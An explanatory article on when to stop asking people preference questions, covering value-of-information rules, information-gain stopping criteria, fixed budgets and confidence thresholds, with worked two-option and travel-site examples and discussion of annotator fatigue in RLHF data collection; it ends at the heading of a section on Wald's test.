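# When to stop asking people about their preferences: stopping rules, question costs and annotator fatigue

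## Preference elicitation and the decision to stop

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants by asking questions, usually "which of these two do you prefer?". Shopping sites use it to recommend products, clinicians use it to help patients choose between treatments, and AI developers use it to train language models on people's comparisons of model outputs. Answering takes effort, and the number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of alternatives. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, note that comparing every pair of 15 alternatives takes 105 judgments. An elicitation system therefore needs a stopping rule, which is a rule for when to stop asking.

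Stopping early is often safe, because a good decision rarely requires complete knowledge of someone's preferences. If an outcome cannot occur in the situation at hand, the person's feelings about it have no bearing on the choice. Other preferences do bear on the choice, but so slightly that finding them out costs more than it brings. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, made this argument and set out the framework that much later work follows. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of acting step by step on incomplete information.)

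### How answers change beliefs

The framework starts from a utility function, which assigns each outcome a value to the person, here between 0 and 1. Her utility function is unknown, so the system starts with a probability distribution over all the candidates, called the prior. For example, a household robot with no information about how fast its owner wants it to move might start by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the one she prefers.

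The system then asks a question with a limited set of possible answers. Boutilier used the "standard gamble", in which the person chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes. Most recent systems instead ask the person to compare two options.

People make mistakes, so the system also needs a response model: the assumed probability of each answer, given what the person really prefers. The simplest kind has a fixed error rate, which Boutilier set at 3% in his worked problems. For comparisons the usual choice is the logistic or Bradley–Terry model. If u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two options, then

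P(answer "A") = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)])).

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) uses the term "rationality coefficient" for β, the number that sets how closely a person's answers follow her preferences. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes to pick the better option almost every time. The chance of each answer depends only on β and the difference between the two options' utilities. When β times that difference (A's utility minus B's) is 0, the chance that she answers "A" is 50%; at 1.39 it is 80%, and at 3 about 95%.

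People make more errors when the two options are similar, which a fixed error rate cannot capture. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that asks its owner whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but the owner cannot tell the options apart, so her answer carries almost no information.

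Bayes' rule then turns the answer into a new belief. The system multiplies the prior probability of each candidate utility function by the probability of the observed answer under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(u | answer) ∝ P(answer | u) × P(u).

The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next question. Multiplying in each answer this way assumes, as Bıyık states, that each depends only on the current question and the person's preferences, not on what came before. With a constant β, an answer to a given question counts as much when the question is asked two-hundredth as when it is asked first. In *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) distinguish models that hold an annotator's performance constant from models that let it rise with practice or fall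 with exhaustion and boredom.

### The two-option example

Suppose a system must choose A or B for someone and estimates a 60% probability that she prefers A. A wrong choice loses 10 and a right one loses nothing. Each question adds a loss of 0.3, and each answer matches her actual preference with probability 0.8. If the system chooses now, it picks A, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

The system now asks once. Among 100 people about whom it would hold this same belief, 60 prefer A, and 48 of them answer "A". The other 40 prefer B, and 8 of them answer "A" by mistake. So 48 of the 56 people who answer "A" actually prefer it, and an "A" answer raises the system's belief in A from 60% to 86%. Of the 44 people who answer "B", 12 prefer A, so a "B" answer lowers the belief in A to 27%.

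| | Prefers A | Prefers B | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Answer "A" | 48 | 8 | 86% |
| Answer "B" | 12 | 32 | 27% |

An answer of "A" keeps the choice at A and makes it more likely to be correct, while an answer of "B" switches the choice to B. Each "A" multiplies the odds on A by four and each "B" divides them by four, so one of each returns the belief in A to 60%.

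A reliability of 80% is a reasonable guess. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and favoured the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Someone who answers with 80% reliability, and whose mistakes are independent between sessions, would choose the same response both times in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons. The match is only suggestive, since some of the ten may have changed their minds and some pairs were surely harder than others.

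### What a question costs

The 0.3 in the example combines several kinds of cost. Boutilier's query cost covers the mental burden on the user, the time the question takes and the computation it requires. In his worked problems it ranges from 0.01 to 0.08, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. He kept the cost of a given question constant for simplicity. *Value of Information* (2026), on when AI agents should consult their users, also uses a constant cost, so ten questions cost ten times as much as one, but it acknowledges that real cognitive load is less regular. Bıyık and colleagues allow the cost to depend on how long the answer takes, how hard the question is to interpret and how many similar questions the person has already seen. Only the last of these makes the cost rise during a session.

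The obvious cost of hiring annotators is their pay. Herde and colleagues found four pricing schemes in the literature: a flat price per answer, a price that varies with the annotator, one that varies with the question (such as a cent per second of voicemail), and one that varies with both. Under a flat price, annotators earn nothing extra for questions that take longer, so they have a reason to hurry.

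Annoyance is harder to quantify, and counting questions captures only part of it. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that ask customers clarifying questions. They gave each question a burden score of one point, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, as when an agent asks a shopper for a price that is already on the product page. Human judges then compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher total score more effortful 75% of the time.

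Finally, the person may quit. Birkeland, Haakonsson and Möller (2026), in *Factors Influencing Response Rates in National Internet-Based Questionnaires*, analysed a survey sent to 22,288 Danish men in versions of different lengths. Of those who received the shortest version, 33% completed it, compared with 27% for the longest, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the survey's other features and the men's backgrounds. Factors other than length also drove people away. Of the 1,149 men who gave up after finishing the introductory text, only 378 got past the first page of questions. In *Implications for Electronic Surveys in Inpatient Settings*, about 15–20% of hospital patients dropped out within the first 100 items, and more quit a 174-item survey than a 111-item one.

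When a user quits, the system loses her answers to all the later questions as well as the current one. The risk of her quitting therefore matters most early on, when the system still has a lot to learn from her. A shop may also lose her as a customer.

### Four families of stopping rule

Given a belief and a cost, designers have four main ways of deciding that the system has asked enough:

- A value-of-information rule ends the questioning when the next answer would improve the final decision by less than the question costs.
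- A fixed budget ends it after a number of questions that the designer chose in advance.
- A confidence threshold ends it once the posterior probability that the leading option is best reaches a chosen level.
- A regret rule ends it once the recommended option's largest possible loss, given the preferences not yet ruled out, is small enough.

Different rules can end the session at different points for the same person. In the two-option example, a budget of one question ends the session whatever she says. A threshold of 85% ends it if she says "A", but not if she says "B", because the system's confidence in its new favourite is then only 73%. Designers also combine the rules. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's procedure can run with both a cap on questions and a bound on the probability of a serious mistake, and it reports at the end which of the two stopped it.

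### Ending a session and ending elicitation

Stopping can mean ending one person's session or ending elicitation altogether, after which the system acts on the answers it has. When a system asks a user about her own preferences, it usually does both at once, when it has learned enough to make a recommendation. If she is tired and the decision can wait, however, the system can end the session, save its posterior and resume another day. It can't put the remaining questions to someone else, because other people's answers don't settle what she wants.

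In paid annotation, no decision depends on any single annotator's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, a common way of training language models, annotators compare pairs of responses. Developers pool the comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a program that scores responses. They typically use the Bradley–Terry formula again, with scores in place of utilities, and find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Then they train the language model to produce responses that score highly. When one annotator stops, another can take the next pair. Herde and colleagues accordingly describe the task as choosing which annotator answers which question at which time.

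An annotator's session should end when her next answer is worth less, for its price, than the next answer from a fresh annotator. Collection as a whole should end only when no available annotator's answer is worth its price. A project can therefore end every session after an hour and still collect comparisons for months. The same reasoning applies when the aim is explicitly to learn about a group, as in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026), which applies Bayes' rule to the preferences of respondents taken together.

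Swapping annotators is harmless only if they are interchangeable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, and notes that these assumptions often fail in practice. If people with certain views tire or quit sooner, the reward model reflects the views of those who stay.

Annotators sometimes stop before the planned end of elicitation. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked each participant for 600 answers, but only 17 of 30 people in one study and 29 of 82 in another gave them all. The analysis kept only those who had given at least 300 answers, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

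### Four ways for answers to go wrong

Whether a session should end early depends on what is happening to the answers, and four different problems can look alike in the data.

Random error doesn't favor either response. A person who compares the same two responses on Monday and Thursday might pick A once and B once, but over many such pairs she switches from A to B about as often as from B to A. The response model already allows for this, so if its assumed reliability is right, random error slows learning but doesn't bias the estimates of her preferences.

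Fatigue is a fall in reliability or effort that comes from answering for a long time, and rest may reverse it. One possible sign is longer runs of identical labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators and found that their average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch, with a consistent rise in two of the three. Runs can also lengthen because neighbouring texts deserve the same label, so the pattern doesn't prove fatigue. Fatigue does harm when the response model still uses the person's earlier reliability. If reliability in the two-option example had slipped to 60% unnoticed, an "A" should raise the belief only to 69%, but the system would still raise it to 86%.

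Drift is a systematic shift in the standard a person applies. For example, an annotator who rejects curt responses in the morning may accept them by the afternoon. Drift is easy to miss because her answers stay as consistent as before, and collecting more of them in the afternoon only gives the new standard more weight in the data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that such shifts, caused by the conditions of annotation, carry over into the reward model and the training that follows.

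Satisficing means giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out the best one. An annotator who always picks the left-hand response is satisficing, and if the system swaps the two sides, her stated preference flips. Tired people may well satisfice, but a rested annotator paid a flat rate may also do it from the first question, and a break will not stop her.

All four descriptions assume that the person has a preference, which her answers may or may not match. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that she always has one. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no settled opinion on. They recommend repeating items to expose answers with no stable opinion behind them, and randomising order to expose satisficing. However, repeating items can miss misunderstandings, because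 an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant "supportive" can give the same answer every time.

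## Theory: stopping when the next answer is worth less than it costs

The value-of-information rule compares the decision a system would make now with the decision it would make after one more answer. The expected improvement is the expected value of information, or EVOI. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define it for recommender systems. For each answer r that a person might give to a question q, the system works out its new belief and finds the option with the highest expected utility under that belief. It averages these utilities, weighting each by the probability of the answer, and subtracts the expected utility of the best option now:

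EVOI(q) = Σ P(r | q) × EU*(belief after r) − EU*(belief now).

Here EU* is the expected utility of the best option under a given belief, and the sum runs over the possible answers.

EVOI is never negative, because the system can always ignore an answer. It is zero when no possible answer would change the system's choice, however much the answer would reveal about the person. The one-step rule ends the session when no single question has an EVOI above its cost. This rule was already in use when Boutilier wrote in 2002. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for software that must decide whether to ask, assist or act, gives the same formula, with the burden of asking subtracted.

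### One answer in the two-option example

Let p be the probability the system assigns to its current top option being right, and r the reliability of an answer. If the system chooses now, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is 10 × (1 − p).

Suppose it asks first. An answer that agrees with the favourite changes nothing. An answer that disagrees divides the odds on the favourite by r/(1 − r), and this is enough to make the system switch only if p is less than r. In that case the final choice always follows the answer, so it is wrong only when the answer is wrong, and the expected loss is 10 × (1 − r). If p is greater than r, the system keeps its favourite whatever she says. Therefore

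EVOI = 10 × max(0, r − p).

The first answer is worth 10 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 2.0, well above its cost of 0.3. This matches the earlier table, in which the system chooses wrongly for 40 people in 100 without a question and for 20 in 100 after one question.

EVOI falls to 0.3 when the belief reaches 77%, so the one-step rule stops there. A first answer of "A" takes the belief past 77% and ends the session. After a first answer of "B", the belief in the new favourite is only 73%, so a second answer is worth 0.73 and the system asks again.

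The value of a question also depends on how good the alternatives are. *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) gives the example of a software agent that sells a household's spare energy to a neighbour. One deal has a known utility. The other could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1 to the householder, or 0.75 on average, and the agent can ask her whether it is worth more than 0.75. A "yes" confirms the deal that the agent already favoured. A "no" lowers that deal's expected utility to 0.625, which changes the agent's choice only if the known deal is worth more than that. If the known deal is worth 0.7 and the neighbour is sure to accept either, the question is worth half of 0.7 − 0.625, or 0.0375. If the neighbour accepts each deal only half the time, the question is worth a quarter of that.

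### Why the one-step rule can stop too soon

Suppose the system's belief in A is exactly 80%. A single "B" answer would lower it to 50%, which gives the system no reason to switch. One more answer is therefore worth nothing, and under the one-step rule the system stops asking.

Two answers are worth more than they cost. Both will be "B" with probability 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and the belief in A then falls to 20%. Staying with A would then lose 8 on average and switching to B would lose 2, so switching saves 6 in 16% of cases, or 0.96 overall, while the two questions cost 0.6. The system can do better by asking the second question only if the first answer is "B", which happens 32% of the time. This lowers the expected cost to about 0.40 without changing the saving.

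In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), Krause and Guestrin proved that the expected value of information (EVOI) does not always have diminishing returns, because it may take several observations to "convince" a decision-maker to change course. Many other quantities do have diminishing returns, or submodularity, which means that an observation adds less the more observations one already has. For those quantities, picking the best single observation at each step gets within a constant factor of the best possible set, but this guarantee does not extend to EVOI.

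Boutilier gives an example where following the one-step rule means asking no questions. Six outcomes form a ring. The person likes two neighbouring outcomes (worth about 0.95 each) and dislikes the other four (about 0.05 each), and each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one they like. Each of six risky options gives a 50% chance of each of two neighbouring outcomes. A seventh, safe option is worth about 0.75.

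At the start, a risky option is worth 0.35. Suppose the system asks about outcome 1 and learns that she likes it. Two pairs remain possible, and the best risky option is now worth 0.725, still less than the safe one. No single answer can make a risky option better than the safe one, so at the start every question has an EVOI of zero. But a further question that separated the two remaining pairs would raise the expected utility to 0.95. If her answers were always right, two or three questions would identify the pair. With Boutilier's question cost of 0.02, the total cost would be at most 0.06, for a gain of 0.2.

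### Elicitation as a sequential decision problem

Boutilier's remedy is to value a question by everything it might lead to. In his POMDP, the hidden state is the person's utility function, which the system never sees directly. The system has two kinds of action: it can ask a question, which costs something and changes its belief, or make a final decision, which ends the process. The value of a belief P is then the better of stopping and continuing:

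V(P) = max { EU*(P), max over q of [ −c(q) + Σ P(r | q) × V(P after r) ] }.

V appears on both sides, so the value of asking now includes the value of being able to ask again later. The one-step rule replaces the V on the right with EU*, as if the system had to decide straight after the next answer. Boutilier discounts later rewards slightly. He also assumes that the utility function stays fixed, and leaves changing preferences to future work.

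A short calculation solves the equation for the two-option example because the belief is a single number. The best plan is to keep asking at a belief of 91% and stop by 94%, whereas the one-step rule stops at 77%. The table gives the expected loss from a wrong choice plus the cost of the questions.

| Starting belief in A | Choose now | One-step rule | Full look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.00 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
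| 80% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.17 |

The one-step rule achieves almost nine-tenths of the possible saving when the system starts out 60% confident in its guess, but none when it starts at 80%. Looking only one step ahead therefore sacrifices the most when the system already has a firm guess that could still be wrong.

Real problems are far harder to solve. With n outcomes, a belief is a probability density over an n-dimensional space of utility functions. Boutilier's questions also vary continuously, since each gamble can use any probability, and the value function has no convenient formula. The description of the belief also grows, because each answer can split every component in two. A belief that starts with one component could have over a million after 20 questions.

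Boutilier therefore approximated the value function and pruned the belief state. For a problem with four outcomes and six possible decisions, 160,000 rounds of updating took 3.3 hours on a 933-megahertz PC. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each round took nearly eight times as long. The system did this work in advance, so during a session it could pick its next action in hundredths of a second. However, errors in the approximation often made it loop or ask nonsensical questions, including questions about preferences it had already estimated well enough to make a decision.

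Faster computers are of limited help because, as Krause and Guestrin point out, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, and the work of planning grows exponentially with the number of states. They also proved that no efficient exact method exists for value-of-information problems in general, even in "naive Bayes" models, where the observations depend on one hidden variable and are otherwise independent. Standard preference elicitation has this structure, with the person's preferences as the hidden variable.

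Looking a fixed number of questions ahead is a compromise. Baarslag and Kaisers note that their one-step method can be extended this way if the agent evaluates sequences of questions as it does single ones. Their experiments offered the agent 258 questions, which make 66,564 ordered pairs. They add that short-sighted planning may be preferable when the agent's information changes quickly, as it does when the other side keeps making offers.

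Even one step can take a long time to compute. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that an exact search for the best question over 506 products took two weeks, while a heuristic took 0.05 seconds. The heuristic starts with any set of products to compare. It replaces each product with the one the system would recommend if the user chose the original from the set, and repeats until the set stops changing.

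Viappiani and Boutilier also found a way to leave the stopping decision to the user. If users answer without error, the set of products most likely to contain something a user wants is also the best set to ask her about when planning only one question ahead. A shop can therefore show her good recommendations and treat her choice among them as an answer, until she decides to stop. This suits shopping better than paid annotation, where annotators have no use for the result.

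### When one step is enough

In some problems the one-step test never stops too soon. Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, studied an agent that buys software for a user and can ask her how much she values any offer. They assumed that the offers' values are independent, that her reply reveals an offer's value exactly, and that the agent may accept or propose only offers it has asked about. The problem then matches Pandora's problem, solved by Martin Weitzman in 1979, in which a searcher pays to open boxes and keeps the best thing found.

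The solution gives each unexamined offer an index z, defined by

E[max(0, x − z)] = c,

where x is the offer's unknown value and c is the cost of asking. The index is the value of the best known offer at which a question about this one would exactly pay for itself. The agent asks about the offer with the highest index, and stops when the best offer it knows is worth more than every remaining index.

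Baarslag and Gerding give the example of a buyer, Alice, for whom each question costs 0.2 and no deal is worth 0.2. The first offer could be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. The third is worth between 0.8 and 0.9, but the seller has only a 50% chance of accepting it. The offers' indices are 0.37, 0.30 and 0.325 respectively. The first two offers are both worth 0.5 on average, but the agent should ask about the first before the second because the first is more likely to turn out very good. If Alice values the first offer above 0.325, the third offer's index, the agent stops. Otherwise it asks about the third.

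Once the agent's best known offer beats every index, no single question is worth its cost. Neither is any series of questions, because each reply can only raise the value of the best known offer, which makes the remaining questions less useful. This argument assumes that answers are certain and that options are independent. The two-option example violates certainty, since two unreliable answers can be worth their cost together when one alone is not. Boutilier's ring violates independence, since learning that the user likes outcome 1 changes what the system believes about outcomes 2 and 6.

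### Measuring answers in bits

Bıyık and colleagues measure how much an answer reveals about the person's preferences, regardless of the decision that follows. Their measure is information gain, the expected fall in entropy. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. They write the gain from a question as

gain = H(answer) − average H(answer | preferences).

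The first term is the system's uncertainty about what she will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew her preferences exactly, because her answers are not fully reliable. A good question is therefore easy for her to answer, but its answer is hard for the system to predict. At the start of the two-option example, the terms are 0.99 and 0.72 bits, so one answer gains 0.27 bits.

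The second term corrects a flaw in an older criterion, volume removal, which scores a question only by how unpredictable its answer is. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal, even though its information gain is zero. Choosing the question with the highest information gain remains a common method. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on teaching robots what people want, selects each comparison this way.

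To obtain a stopping rule, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c(Q) from the gain. Their theorem states that the system should stop if and only if every available question has a negative net gain. This is a one-step rule, and the theorem claims that it is optimal over any number of steps. The proof considers a list of n questions:

1. The total gain is the gain from the first question, plus the gain from the second given the first answer, and so on. This is the chain rule for information, and it always holds.
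2. Given the earlier answers, each later question gains no more, on average, than it would if the system asked it now. This is the diminishing-returns property that EVOI lacks.
3. If even the best single question has a negative net gain, the net gain of the whole list is at most n times that negative number. Every list therefore loses.

Conversely, if some question has a net gain of zero or more, asking it and then stopping is at least as good as stopping now.

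The second step needs a condition because, as *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows, information gain does not always have diminishing returns. Suppose the unknown is whether two fair coin tosses match. Seeing one toss reveals nothing about this, but seeing both settles it. The paper also proves that diminishing returns hold when the observations are independent of one another given the unknown, which the usual response model assumes.

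The third step also assumes that the cost of a question does not fall as the session goes on. If costs rise, later questions lose even more and the proof still holds. The proof can fail if the first question carries a one-off cost, such as reading the instructions.

### A counterexample to the stopping theorem

Even when these conditions hold, the proof covers only lists of questions that the system fixes in advance. Step 2 holds on average over the earlier answers, but an adaptive system can save a question for the cases where those answers make it informative.

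Suppose a travel site has four equally common types of customer. Types a1 and a2 want a seaside holiday, the first in a lively resort and the second in a quiet one. Types b1 and b2 want a mountain holiday, again lively and quiet. The site can ask three questions:

- Question 1 asks whether the customer prefers the sea or the mountains. It separates a from b and gains 1 bit. It costs 1.1.
- The seaside follow-up asks her to choose between a lively and a quiet seaside resort. It separates a1 from a2, but b types, who want neither, answer at random. It gains 1 bit for half the customers and nothing for the rest, or 0.5 on average, and costs 0.75.
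- The mountain follow-up does the same for b1 and b2, at the same cost.

No question is worth asking on its own, so by the theorem the site should ask none. But it could ask Question 1 and then the follow-up that matches the answer.

| Plan | Gain (bits) | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 only | 1.0 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| One follow-up only | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Both follow-ups | 1.0 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
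| Question 1 and a follow-up fixed in advance | 1.5 | 1.85 | −0.35 |
| All three questions | 2.0 | 2.60 | −0.60 |
| Question 1, then the matching follow-up | 2.0 | 1.85 | +0.15 |

Every fixed list of questions has a negative net value, as the proof shows. The adaptive plan identifies the customer's type exactly and has a positive net value. The seaside follow-up gains one bit after the answer "sea" and nothing after "mountains". Its average gain is 0.5 bits, so step 2 is correct, but the adaptive plan asks the question only after "sea".

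The same thing can happen when all questions cost the same. Suppose each costs 0.6 and customers answer Question 1 correctly only 89% of the time. Question 1 then gains 0.5 bits, the same as each follow-up, so asking any one question alone still loses 0.1. After Question 1, the matching follow-up gains 0.89 bits, so the two together gain 1.39 bits at a total cost of 1.2.

Later papers that use the same objective acknowledge part of this gap. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues used diminishing returns to argue that choosing the best question at each step is nearly as informative as choosing the best possible sequence. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) extends the method but drops that guarantee, explaining that information gain has diminishing returns for fixed sets of questions but not for adaptive ones. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021)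 and Bıyık's 2022 thesis make the same point. Yet the 2020 paper restates the stopping theorem and proves it by the same sum over a fixed list.

The theorem's rule can err only by stopping too early. It continues only when at least one question is worth its cost in bits, but it may stop when an adaptive plan would still be worthwhile. The risk is greatest when an early answer determines which later questions make sense, as in a shop that sells many kinds of product. There is no such risk if no answer can lead to a question that gains more than the best one available now. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues found that the rule stops close to the best point in a sequence of questions. But the method chose each question without looking ahead, so the simulations could not show whether a better adaptive plan existed.

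### Bits are not utility

The information-gain rule also subtracts the time a question takes, or the annoyance it causes, from the bits of information gained. This makes sense only with an exchange rate between them, and the two-option example shows that no single rate works.

| Belief in the favourite | EVOI of one answer | Information gain (bits) | EVOI per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 0.28 | 10.8 |
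| 60% | 2.0 | 0.27 | 7.5 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last two rows only partly count against measuring answers in bits. At 80%, one answer has no value alone, but two together are worth collecting. The first answer therefore has zero EVOI but positive information gain. Stopping when the next answer's expected information gain falls below about 0.08 bits reproduces the best plan for this example exactly. But the right threshold depends on the stakes. If a wrong choice lost 100 instead of 10, the best plan would include many more questions, while a rule with the same threshold would still stop at the same belief.

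Information gain also counts facts that have no bearing on the decision. If the travel site sold only seaside holidays, learning which kind of mountain resort a customer likes would still count as up to one bit. Vendrov and colleagues object to information-based methods in general because often only a small part of the information affects the recommendation. Baarslag and Kaisers compared the two approaches in simulated negotiations. Their agent, which chose questions by EVOI, earned more at every question cost than agents that asked a set number of questions chosen to halve the remaining uncertainty.

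Bıyık and colleagues set the constant in their cost formula using 100 simulated users rather than anything real users had said or done. For each simulated user, they found the point at which the learned preferences had stopped improving much over three successive questions, and took the value of the constant that would have ended the session there. They then averaged these values. A constant chosen this way is useful for detecting when learning has levelled off, but it does not measure how much people mind being asked.

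Other methods also leave open how much information justifies the cost of a question. *QUIVER* (2026), a method for choosing among designs with several competing objectives, divides information gain by cost. It can ask a person either to compare two designs or to adjust one objective, and if the adjustment costs 15% more, the method chooses it only when it brings at least 15% more information. This ratio lets the system choose between questions without setting an exchange rate between information and cost. It doesn't determine when to stop, because the best remaining question always has some ratio, and the designer must still decide how low is too low. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) uses the value of information instead of bits, but lists the choice of its constants and the effects of short-sighted planning among the questions that still need theoretical analysis.

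### Putting a price on annoyance

Research on automated negotiation has gone furthest in weighing users' annoyance against the value of the outcome. Baarslag and Gerding define "user bother cost" as the utility a user loses when the agent disturbs her with a question. They measure it on the same scale as the outcome's utility and subtract one from the other. If Alice gets a deal worth 0.9 after two questions with a bother cost of 0.2 each, her net utility is 0.5. This method doesn't use bits, so it needs no exchange rate between bits and question costs. The bother cost can also differ from question to question.

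The size of the cost is still an assumption. Baarslag and Gerding ran their simulations with costs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Above about 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and walk away from the negotiation. Baarslag and Kaisers also tried a range of costs, and found that their agent did significantly better than one that asked nothing as long as each question cost less than 6% of the highest possible utility. A designer can use these results to choose a policy once the cost is known, but both papers leave the question of how to set the cost for a given user to future work. Baarslag and Gerding suggest taking it from research on human–computer interaction, distinguishing patient users from impatient ones, and accounting for how much the agent has bothered the user recently.

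The 2020 Automated Negotiation League, a competition, also used this idea. Agents started with only a partial ranking of the possible outcomes and could pay a fee to question a user during the negotiation. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes agents that run negotiation and questioning as two parallel processes. The fee makes entrants consider whether each question is worth asking, but it is a competition rule, not a finding about people.

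A designer who can't measure how much a question annoys people can still calculate the cost at which the decision to ask would change. At the start of the two-option example, the one-step rule asks if a question costs less than 2.0, a fifth of the harm of a wrong choice, so it asks whether the true cost is 0.1 or 1. If the person answers "B", the threshold falls to 0.73. The system should then ask again if the cost is 0.1, but the one-step rule stops if it is 1.

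## Theory: fixed budgets, confidence thresholds and regret bounds

Value-of-information rules need a prior, a response model and a question cost on the same scale as the final decision. Of the other three families, fixed budgets need none of these, confidence thresholds don't need the question cost, and regret bounds don't need the prior.

### Fixed budgets

The main advantage of a fixed budget is that everyone knows the workload beforehand. A clinic can book appointments of a set length, and a person can decide whether she has time before she starts. Everyone answers the same number of questions, so a researcher who compares people does not end up with more data on the indecisive ones. The rule also works without a posterior, so a faulty response model cannot change the length of a session.

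Researchers with elaborate ways of choosing questions still use budgets by default. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) want to learn how clinicians weigh 13 symptoms and side effects of Parkinson's disease against one another, to work out which of two drugs suits each patient. Their method picks the comparison whose answer should reveal most about the treatment decision, and stops after a set number of comparisons, "reflecting available clinician time". They tried budgets from 20 to 150 comparisons, but with a simulated clinician, so the budgets weren't based on a real clinician's schedule.

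Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, train reward models for simulated robots on 60 comparisons by default, choosing each comparison by its information gain. Bıyık had earlier co-written the theorem on using information gain to decide when to stop, but these sessions run to 60 comparisons however low the gain falls.

A budget can also be a sum of money. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, used paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to estimate what different kinds of question cost, from comparing two hotels to ranking several. Their system repeatedly buys the question with the most information per unit of cost, and stops when it can't afford any that remain. Like QUIVER, it uses a ratio to choose between questions, but the ratio doesn't determine when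 to stop, so the budget does. The rule gives no credit for unspent money, so the system keeps buying questions even when the answer is already clear.

In the two-option example, the best fixed budget is three questions. The system then follows the majority answer and chooses wrongly 10.4% of the time, for an expected loss of 1.04. Adding 0.90 for the questions brings the total to 1.94. The total is 2.30 with one question, 2.28 with two and 2.08 with five.

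Much of that budget is wasted because the first two answers agree for 68% of people, and the third then can't change the choice. Skipping the third question in those cases lowers the total to 1.74 without adding any mistakes.

A sensible budget also depends on how the system picks its questions. When the two drugs differed strongly in Giordani and colleagues' tests, 80 comparisons chosen by their method gave a mean squared error of 0.0013 in the estimated treatment effects, while 150 random comparisons gave 0.0113. A designer who reuses a budget from a less efficient method may therefore ask far more questions than she needs to.

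### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold lets the length of the session depend on the answers, so people whose preferences are still in doubt get more questions. With a 95% threshold in the two-option example, 40% of people finish after two questions because both answers are "A". About 16% need six or more because their answers keep contradicting each other.

The table compares the rules from the same starting belief of 60%.

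| Rule | Average number of questions | Wrong choices | Expected loss plus question cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 40% | 4.00 |
| Fixed budget of three | 3 | 10.4% | 1.94 |
| One-step rule | 1.7 | 12.4% | 1.75 |
| 90% threshold | 2.9 | 5.9% | 1.47 |
| 95% threshold | 3.7 | 3.3% | 1.45 |
| 99% threshold | 6.6 | 0.4% | 2.02 |

The 90% threshold uses slightly fewer questions than the fixed budget and leads to just over half as many mistakes. Even when an organisation's total budget is fixed at an average of three questions per person, it does better to let some sessions end after two questions and others run to six than to ask everyone three.

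With a 99% threshold, the system does worse than with a budget of three, because it keeps asking questions when the added certainty isn't worth another question. With an 85% threshold, it behaves exactly like the one-step rule.

A confidence threshold relies on the response model. Suppose the system assumes that answers are 80% reliable when they are only 65% reliable. With a 95% threshold, it chooses wrongly 17% of the time but calculates an error rate of about 3%. Fatigue can cause the same false confidence partway through a session. The budget of three questions still does worse, with 28% wrong choices and a total of 3.72 against 3.26, because it collects fewer answers. A fixed budget prevents a bad response model from changing the length of the session, but it doesn't improve the decisions.

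### Wald's test

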